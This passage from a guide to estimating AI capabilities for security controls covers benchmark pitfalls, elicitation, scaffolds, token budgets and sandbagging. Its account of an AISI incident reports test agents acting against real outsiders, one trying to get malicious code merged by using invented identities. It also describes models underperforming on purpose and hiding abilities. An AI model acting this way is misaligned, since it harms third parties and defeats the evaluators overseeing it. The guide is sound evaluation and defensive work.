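where *s*ₜ measures how improbable token *t* was under the claimed model, *H*ₜ is the value expected on average, and σₜ² is its variance. The method then finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most of an honest host's quirks, which shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model leaves individual answers that still look odd. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares the count with what honest set-ups produce.

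In 13 of 16 test settings, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that swapped 10% of its answers. It used 200 requests, which cost under $0.16. It never detected one substitute, an older Qwen model served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so it cannot check a closed model such as Fable 5.

### A scheduled comparison

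For closed models, a firm can watch for changes by giving the system the same private test at regular intervals:

1. *Build the set.* Choose about 200 tasks that resemble the firm's real jobs and its proxy tasks, and do not publish them. A dishonest host will find them harder to recognise than a public benchmark.
2. *Measure the starting point several times.* Nobody can go back later and rerun the old system.
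3. *Repeat on fixed dates.* Use the same account, host and interface as the working agent, and spread the tasks over several sessions and times of day.
4. *Log each task.* Note which model answered, and any refusal, fallback or timeout.

The tasks are never completely private once they reach a vendor's servers. Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on those terms. A firm can keep some tasks in reserve.

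Suppose that the agent passes 160 of 200 tasks in January and 142 of 200 in February. The rates are 80% and 71%, and the combined rate is 302/400, or 0.755. If nothing had changed, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043,

and so *z* = (0.80 − 0.71) / 0.043 ≈ 2.1. A gap that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 4% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, something has changed.

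That formula treats the two runs as unrelated samples. Because both runs use the same tasks, the firm can get a more precise answer by counting the tasks whose results changed. If 30 tasks went from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass, *z* is (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12), or about 2.8.

The firm will still miss small changes. It would need about 2,900 tasks in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in score from 80% to 77%.

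Frequent checks bring false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of one, twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), and weekly checks have a 93% chance. Comparing every month with the same January run makes the checks less independent, because an unusually high January score would make every later month look worse. Dividing the 5% by the number of checks is a simple correction that works whether or not the checks are independent. With twelve checks, the firm would then need a *z* of about 2.9 before declaring a change. February's 2.1 falls short of that, but it would justify rerunning the test immediately.

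Even a confirmed drop may have a cause other than lost capability, so the firm should first check the log for refusals, fallbacks and timeouts, then the configuration record for new settings. If the weights are the same and a classifier or a lower effort setting explains the drop, the earlier, higher figure remains the estimate for any control that has to hold without that restriction. The firm should raise its estimate as soon as a rise is confirmed, whatever the cause, because the system has just performed at the higher level. Because of the harm an underestimate can do, it makes sense to act on a suspected rise at a *z* of 2 and accept some false alarms.

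## Reading vendor announcements and benchmark scores

Most firms first learn what a new model can do from its vendor's announcement, often from a *headline score*, a single benchmark figure. The vendor chose the test set-up for that figure, and a customer may never use a similar one. A good start is to fill in the configuration record for the vendor's test, using the announcement, its footnotes and the system card. Each line left blank makes the score harder to use.

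### Compute, attempts and scaffolds

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the next-best model scored 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, the research institute Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10%. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen, who had attributed the higher figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model had more computing time for each problem than customers would get. Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, or tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used.

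A customer choosing a tool needed the 10% figure, and someone judging a control also needed the 25% figure. Both are now out of date, since models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 (Benjamin Todd, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

The number of attempts matters just as much. Many vendors count a task as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds, which footnotes usually write as "pass@*k*". If the system solves a task with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

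1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A system that succeeds on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in twelve attempts 93% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists about fifteen hacking tests. Most scores on them count a single attempt, but Anthropic's test on financial contracts allows eight and OpenAI's simulated networks allow sixteen. Without results for each task, nobody can convert one kind of score into the other. A score of 81% within three attempts fits an average single-attempt rate of 43% if every task is equally hard, or 81% if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. The relevant number of attempts for a control is how many the system would get before someone stopped it.

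Scaffolds can change a score by a similar amount. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general office-style tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, or by 14 if runs that crashed because of a software fault count as failures. One scaffold had different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

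A vendor's comparison table can mix scaffolds from one column to the next, and a two-point lead in such a table is very weak evidence of greater capability. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it ran its own model at maximum effort, mostly inside Claude Code. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company took its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs.

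### Picking the best result

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the launch. The leaderboard's operators let some companies do this and publish only the score they liked best.

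Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are all equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 20 points (two standard errors) too high on average. Variants that really differ give the vendor a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that is little reason to doubt the experiment with identical copies.

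One sign of this kind of selection is a leaderboard entry whose name differs from the identifier customers get. Another is a score that drops when outsiders test the released model.

Vendors also choose which tests to report. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave a score for a US school mathematics olympiad but none for FrontierMath, and OpenAI did the reverse, so readers could not compare the two models in mathematics. To find such gaps, an assessor can list the tests the vendor reported for its previous model, add those its rivals report, and check which are missing from the new announcement. Some omissions are innocent, since vendors also drop tests that have become too easy.

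### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers, so its score partly reflects memorization. The risk is high for tests built from public material. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI warns that success on it may not carry over to private code.

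A contaminated model may reproduce details that are not in the question. It also tends to score better on old public questions than on new or private ones, so a private reserve of questions is the best check. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and could see the solutions to all but a holdout set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Access alone is not evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. If it had, o3 should have done noticeably worse on the holdout problems than on the rest.

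A vendor can also raise a score without leaked answers by training on questions of the same type. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on increasing amounts of Chatbot Arena data. When that data made up 70% of the mix, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

### Faulty tasks and ceilings

Some test items are faulty. If a share *f* of the tasks reject correct answers, a perfect system that neither guesses nor has memorized the expected answers will score only 1 − *f*. Scores below that ceiling understate ability, and dividing by 1 − *f* gives a rough correction. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, but estimates that this is possible for only 60–70% of them. Epoch AI therefore sets the ceiling at 65%, so a raw score of 40% is about 62% of the achievable score.

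| Test | Tasks that reject correct answers | Highest fair score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | About 6.5% | About 93% | 90.2% (GPT-4.1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16.4% | At most 83.6% | 93.9% (Mythos Preview) |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 23–25% | About 75–77% | 80.3% (Mythos 5) |

The MMLU figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For SWE-bench Verified, *How good is Mythos?* uses an OpenAI audit that found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks. Mythos Preview's score is so high that it must have passed more than 50 of those 82, even if it passed all the others. Some of the faulty tasks require a function name that the instructions never give, and a model is unlikely to guess many of those. Anthropic said memorisation was not the main reason for the model's gains, but that is hard to believe for this test.

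OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of software engineers found 249. Not every fault lowers scores, since the engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was a test so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The table leaves out the lenient tasks, and the top score is still above the ceiling.

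A test also stops separating good systems from better ones when their scores approach its maximum. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024. METR's time horizons have a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the margin of error on its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### Passing the test and doing the job

SWE-bench marks a code change as correct if it passes automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether the people who maintain the software would accept it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers' approval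 rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and that they would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

Some rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

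How much this matters depends on the control. If the payroll firm's agent can open the archive with any script that works, however untidy, the automatic score is the better guide. If the control is a person who approves code, the maintainers' verdicts are more relevant.

### Incentives in both directions

High scores attract customers, investors and press coverage. Low scores on dangerous abilities make a release easier to defend, because companies and governments attach conditions to models that cross certain thresholds. These incentives can affect results even if nobody lies. A team that wants a high coding score will keep trying scaffolds and settings until the score stops rising, while a team that needs a hacking score below a threshold has little reason to try more of them once it has one.

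Both incentives can apply to the same announcement. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot presented K3.1 Pro both as its most capable open-weight model in its size class and as a model with reduced hacking skills. Claims of danger can also work as advertising. Sceptics accused Anthropic of this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and said that the model was much better at finding software flaws and at writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of those flaws.

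### Checking the Mythos Preview claims

Two analyses of the public evidence, made within about a month of each other, reached different estimates of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *How good is Mythos?* put the model less than a month ahead of the trend, roughly level with GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI used an index that combines many hacking tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

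Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several tests were also close to their ceilings. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially at its ceiling, with Mythos Preview scoring 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Those scores were the strongest evidence in the May analysis against a large jump. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap, so the claim about writing exploits holds up, although the size of the jump remains uncertain.

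Epoch AI could not confirm a comparable jump in finding flaws, and no public test of that skill was still hard enough to show one. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily checked software, and people had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Readers can infer little about ability from a count of discoveries unless they also know how much searching went into it.

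This dispute was about how far Mythos Preview had moved ahead of earlier models. A firm judging a control needs to know the model's absolute level of capability, and Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws. The firm should therefore have assumed that the model had both abilities from April onwards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of an ability

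Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training. It tested the effect on its own set of exploit-writing tasks, which involve recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. Maier reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore reversed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

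Even that may overstate the effect. The three percentages match a test of 21 tasks with 19, 17 and 7 solved, though larger tests could give the same figures. If there were only 21 tasks, the model solved just two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. The number of tasks is one of the first things to look for in any announcement.

The small effect is not surprising, because Moonshot had found that hacking ability grew along with its general training, and it kept the ordinary coding tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

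To show that an ability is gone, a developer would need a score that is low in absolute terms and stays low on tests the developer did not design, even when the model has good tools and reference material. For a model with open weights, testers should also try to restore the ability, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same. They could fine-tune it on security material and record how much training it takes to regain the old score. The removal offers little protection if a few hundred examples are enough, but it has achieved something if regaining the skill takes nearly as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

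### Out-of-date studies

Academic researchers often have no product to sell, but their studies often underestimate current systems because they tested older ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's general index of capability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year.

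The size of the gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when testing took place, and for most of the others Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may choose models more carefully, so their smaller gap probably doesn't represent the whole literature.

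Broad conclusions and missing test details make the problem worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, although the studies tested only particular models. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on. A 2026 journal article that concludes "AI cannot reliably do X" may therefore describe a 2024 model tested with its reasoning mode off.

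Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that newer models would reverse any particular finding. An assessor should look up the model, settings and test date in the methods section and compare them with the system the firm runs. A weaker model's success at the task is still useful evidence about a stronger one, but if the weaker model failed, the firm needs a new test.

### What an announcement can establish

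Like any other test result, a high score in an announcement shows the minimum a model can do, provided that the model neither remembered the answers nor cheated. If an announcement reports that a model wrote working exploits for most of a set of recent flaws, the payroll firm has enough reason to stop assuming that the agent can't break the archive's lock. The firm doesn't need to reproduce the result first, since waiting could leave the archive exposed.

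An announcement can also support a comparison between two systems if the vendor ran both in the same way on enough tasks. Moonshot's test with and without the security material had the right design, as does a vendor's comparison of two of its own models in the same scaffold. A comparison with a rival's published score is much weaker.

Before relying on a vendor's statement that a model cannot do something, a firm should ask what the testers did to raise the model's score, whether they had a reason to stop early, and whether anyone without a stake in the release has also tried to raise it.

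## Measuring the system at its best

A firm that tests its own agent has to answer the same questions it would ask a vendor, mainly how hard the testers tried to raise the score. How hard they should try depends on whose efforts the test is meant to represent.

### A skilled user or the system itself

Testers play either a skilled person trying to get harmful work out of the system or the system itself pursuing its own goal, and the two cases call for different tests. With the payroll archive, an employee might use the agent to look up colleagues' salaries, or the agent might try to access the archive without being asked.

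| Choice | Skilled person using the system | System acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Anything the person could connect or look up, plus the person's own hints | Anything the deployed system can reach, or could build from what it reaches |
| Fine-tuning | Needed if the person could do it, for instance because the weights are public | Needed to remove refusals and habits that would not hold back a system with its own goal |
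| Budget | What the person could afford | Everything the deployment allows over the whole approval period |
| Vendor's safeguards | On, with a second test for someone who has defeated them | Off |

Either result can be higher than the other, because a person can supply an idea when the agent is stuck, and an agent can work through a thousand jobs that would bore a person. If both threats matter, the firm should run both tests and judge the control by the higher score.

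*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of good practice for AI developers, recommends testing a helpful-only version of the model without filters. It also recommends fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent, and perhaps training it in the dangerous subject. Fine-tuning also helps against deliberate underperformance. Most firms that rent a model can do little of this, and they should record each missing step as a reason why the system's true capability may be higher than measured.

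### METR's procedure

METR has drafted an elicitation procedure for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it, without testers having to do all of that work. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them. The draft is old enough that its example of a reference model is GPT-4.

1. *Set up the basics.* Give the model a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to keep track of long tasks, and fine-tune it to use them. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, use the one that scores highest. A new model that handles its tools worse than the previous generation did probably has a poor set-up.
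2. *Split the tasks.* Testers practise on a *development set* and keep a separate *test set* for the end. If they tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the score would partly measure the tuning.
3. *Sort the failures on the development set.* Each one is spurious, real or a trade-off, as explained below.
4. *Fix and repeat.* Testers can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major kinds. They can also stop once they have dealt with the five most important kinds and new ones keep appearing.
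5. *Run the test set.* Correct the spurious failures and leave the real ones.
6. *Check for red flags.*
7. *Try the whole procedure on a reference model*, meaning a model whose abilities are already well known.
8. *Write a report and sign a declaration.*

Sorting the failures into three types takes the most judgement. A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. A *trade-off* has an easy fix for the current task, but that fix might cause problems on other tasks.

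Suppose that the firm's test set contains 40 dummy archives and the agent opens 10 of them, a score of 25%. The 30 failures might break down like this:

| Type | Example | Failures | Treatment | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent stops to ask for permission and nobody answers | 9 | Tell it to continue and rerun; 6 now succeed | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Real | The agent misunderstands how the archive's encryption works | 15 | Try to fix it on the development set, then leave what remains | Still 40% |
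| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | 6 | Treat as spurious, or treat as real after an attempt to fix it | Between 40% and 55% |

METR also lets testers count a spurious failure as a success without rerunning it. If the firm did that for all the spurious failures and trade-offs, the score would be 25 of 40, or 62.5%. The raw score of 25% comes from the same 40 runs, so a score means little unless the report explains how the testers handled failures.

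METR lets testers decide how to treat trade-offs. In a test of a control, it makes sense to treat them as spurious. Someone who wants to open one kind of archive needs only a fix that works on that kind, even if the fix is a poor way to improve a general assistant.

METR distinguishes spurious failures from real ones by asking whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct them. Spurious failures also tend to be in the same direction each time. If an agent always submits its answer unchecked with most of its tokens unused, an instruction can probably fix the problem. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a job will take, the weakness is probably real.

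A team that wants a low score could label every questionable failure as real. METR guards against this by letting a third party read the test runs and confirm that each failure is explained and correctly labeled. Reruns and exclusions should never lower the total score, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

Most red flags are patterns in the scores. Success rates should fall steadily as tasks get harder. If the agent fails many easy tasks, the elicitation is probably poor, and if it passes a few very hard ones, those tasks may be open to lucky guesses. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task suggest unclear instructions or a scaffold that sometimes crashes. A much better score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers tuned the scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

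Testers can check their own methods by running a reference model, a well-known older one, through the same steps as the new model. If the reference model scores far below what others have reported on similar tasks, they would probably underestimate the new model too.

The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they have used is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by asking another team to beat the score. The testers do not have to rule out that someone who tried a hundred strategies would find one that worked. This is reasonable for a team with a deadline, but it means the firm still needs a margin above the declared score.

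### What a different scaffold changes

The best controlled evidence on scaffolds is Starace's comparison on GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The comparison used 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. In one scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting in a simple loop. In another, the same model played a planner, an actor and a rater. In a third, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs that crashed because of one software fault.

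| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **76.4%** | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | **86.0%** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | **83.7%** | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

A different model scores highest on each scaffold. The leads are small, and most scores have a margin of error of seven to ten points either way, so any of the three leads could be due to chance. Opus's first place also depends on leaving out the crashed runs. If they count as failures, Opus drops to 69.8% in that column and GPT-5.5 leads. METR would call these crashes spurious and would rerun the tasks or correct the results. Starace patched the fault before the third attempt, but 314 runs were still affected and none got a clean retry.

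Sonnet comes fourth and Haiku last in every column, so the scaffold reorders only the models that are close in ability. This fits another result Starace cites, from Franck Ndzomga's *Efficient benchmarking of AI agents* (2026), which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of systems stable. A ranking that runs from very weak to very strong systems can stay mostly the same even if the top two swap places.

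Absolute scores can change a lot even when the ranking is stable. *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025), which Starace also cites, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It didn't hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A firm therefore can't assume that a strong model will perform near its best with whatever scaffold is available, especially on hard tasks. It also can't copy another firm's choice of scaffold, since planning first gave Gemini its best result and Haiku its worst.

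Making more tool calls did not bring higher scores either. On the harder questions, the simple loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 for the plan-first scaffold. The most accurate combination, Gemini with a plan, was also the cheapest at $0.23 per correct answer, while the most expensive cost $1.20. These scores may understate what the models could do, because Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

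In practice, the payroll firm should try at least two scaffolds with different structures on the development set and run the better one on the test set.

A much larger experiment found that most scaffolds made little difference, but it measured tendencies rather than capability. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models, each tested without a scaffold and in three different scaffolds. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). Averaged over all models, two of the scaffolds changed the safety score by less than one point. The third, which divides a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

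Those results don't show how much a scaffold can raise a model's skill, but part of the explanation for the 7.3-point drop also applies to capability tests. When the third scaffold divided up multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Gringras found that models scored 9.2 points higher with the options than without, although the two formats used different scoring methods. A tester can catch this kind of fault by reading what the scaffold sends to the model.

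### What a larger token budget changes

The network that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026, called The Last Ones, is also the best public example of how results improve with more computing. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and that AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI tested seven models on the network, all released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the test.

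To picture this as a graph, put the token budget along the bottom, on a scale where each equal distance multiplies the budget by ten. Put the number of completed steps up the side, from 0 to 32. AISI's results then form roughly straight rising lines,

*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *B*,

where *S* is the average number of steps completed, *B* is the budget in tokens, and *b* is the number of steps gained each time the budget grows tenfold. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would average 15.6 steps at 100 million tokens, which makes *b* about 5.8. Each further step costs more tokens than the one before, but AISI saw no point at which progress stopped.

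The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in a later version of AISI's graph, GPT-4o's line flattens early, while the newest models' lines climb steeply past 1 million tokens. A test that stopped at 1 million tokens would miss much of the difference between the old and new models.

Averages also hide the best runs. In AISI's first set of results, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Opus 4.6's best run out of ten later reached 28. If a control depends on the system never finishing the sequence, that run matters more than the average, and it should have served as a warning. Mythos Preview, the next major Anthropic model AISI tested on the network, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, did so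 in 6 of 10.

The firm should measure the budget in the same unit as the real limit, such as tokens or money. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 costs a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview. The two models performed about equally with the same number of tokens, so GPT-5.5 would probably do better with the same amount of money. The test network doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. Extra tokens may help the system less on a network where an alarm ends the session.

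Since the curve may still be rising when the money for testing runs out, the firm needs a rule for when to stop:

1. *Work out the largest budget the system could ever get.* The payroll agent has 2 million tokens per job, but its notes file carries over. It could spread one effort over all 1,000 jobs in the approval period, which makes 2 billion tokens.
2. *Test at budgets that grow tenfold each time*, as far as the firm can afford.
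3. *Stop as soon as the score passes the threshold.* The firm can no longer rely on the control, and more testing will not change that.
4. *Stop if the test reaches the largest budget.* It doesn't matter that the curve is still rising, as long as something enforces the limit.
5. *Otherwise, extend the curve to the largest budget*, using the steepest tenfold gain so far, and treat the result as the estimate.

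For example, suppose the agent opens 5% of the dummy archives with 200,000 tokens, 9% with 2 million and 13% with 20 million, and the firm's threshold is 15%. The score rises four points with each tenfold increase in tokens, and 2 billion tokens is two more increases away, so the estimate is 21%. Although no test run exceeded the threshold, the firm should stop relying on the lock. Alternatively, it could wipe the notes file after every job. If the agent has nowhere else on the server to leave itself notes, the largest budget drops to 2 million tokens, where the measured score is 9%.

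Extending the curve gives only a rough estimate, because the newest models' curves have steepened before. Before accepting a curve that looks flat, testers should raise the token budget tenfold twice more and try another scaffold, since an agent that loses track of its earlier work will stop improving however many tokens it gets.

### Realistic tests and safe tests

A skilled attacker can use the internet, so a test that simulates such an attacker should allow it too. AISI followed this principle until the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident during a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

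On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped every run within about an hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. No agent had broken out of its sandbox, since the tests deliberately allowed internet access.

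The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored in real time. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI says it can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

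AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has since added monitoring of tests as they run, reassessed how it designs them and tightened internet access. Cyber tests used to have internet access by default and now need a specific justification for it. After these changes, AISI could resume most testing. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI also cut off internet access for its frontier models during training in October.

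These limits make tests safer, but they can also lower the scores. An agent that can't download a program it needs may fail a task that it would complete in an attacker's hands. Testers can recover much of what they lose:

- They can keep local copies of the software and documentation that agents usually download.
- They can simulate the outside people and services that a route depends on.
- They can log every blocked request and record a failure that follows from one as unknown.
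- They can rerun an older model under the new limits. If its score falls, so would the new model's, and scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Open internet access also made the results harder to interpret. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and working accounts behind, and agents in later runs found and used them. Runs that share material this way are not independent, and a late success may be partly due to an earlier run. Testers can avoid this by using a closed network and resetting it after each run.

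The payroll firm's agent has no internet access, so a sealed test is realistic when the agent acts alone. The conflict arises only when testing for an employee who might help it, because that person can look things up online. A tester can play the employee, searching the web on a separate computer and typing in whatever seems useful. The agent then gets the help a real accomplice would give, and nothing it does can reach anyone outside the test.

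## Checking for held-back effort and cheating

Better tools and a larger budget raise a score only if the model tries to do the task. They can also inflate the score by giving the model more chances to find a flaw in the test. After fixing ordinary set-up failures, testers still need to check whether the model held back on the tasks it failed or cheated on the ones it passed.

### Why a model may score below its ability

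Refusal is the easiest cause to spot because it is usually explicit in the answer. But a model sometimes attempts a harmful task and does it badly. In the Redwood Research post that sets out the four-step evaluation, Clymer calls this harm aversion and warns that it may persist even in a helpful-only model.

Language models learn largely from human writing, so a model may also do a task the way a person would, even when another method would suit it better. Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that copied the experts' habits might well have scored lower.

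*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that a task is a test. It may lead the model to refuse more often or do worse on purpose, but it doesn't lower a score by itself.

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might do it to serve a goal of its own, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways a model could end up hiding an ability. A developer who tries to train away a dangerous skill may only teach the model not to show it. Training a model not to refuse tasks may stop its open refusals but leave it quietly underperforming. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on safety tests.

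| Cause | What the transcripts may show | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or harm aversion | An open refusal or a feeble attempt | A version trained without refusals |
| Imitation of human limits | Human working habits that don't suit a machine | Suggesting other methods |
| Evaluation awareness | Remarks about a test, or nothing | The same task in more realistic surroundings |
| Sandbagging | Strange mistakes, or nothing | Fine-tuning on similar tasks |

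### Checks that need no further training

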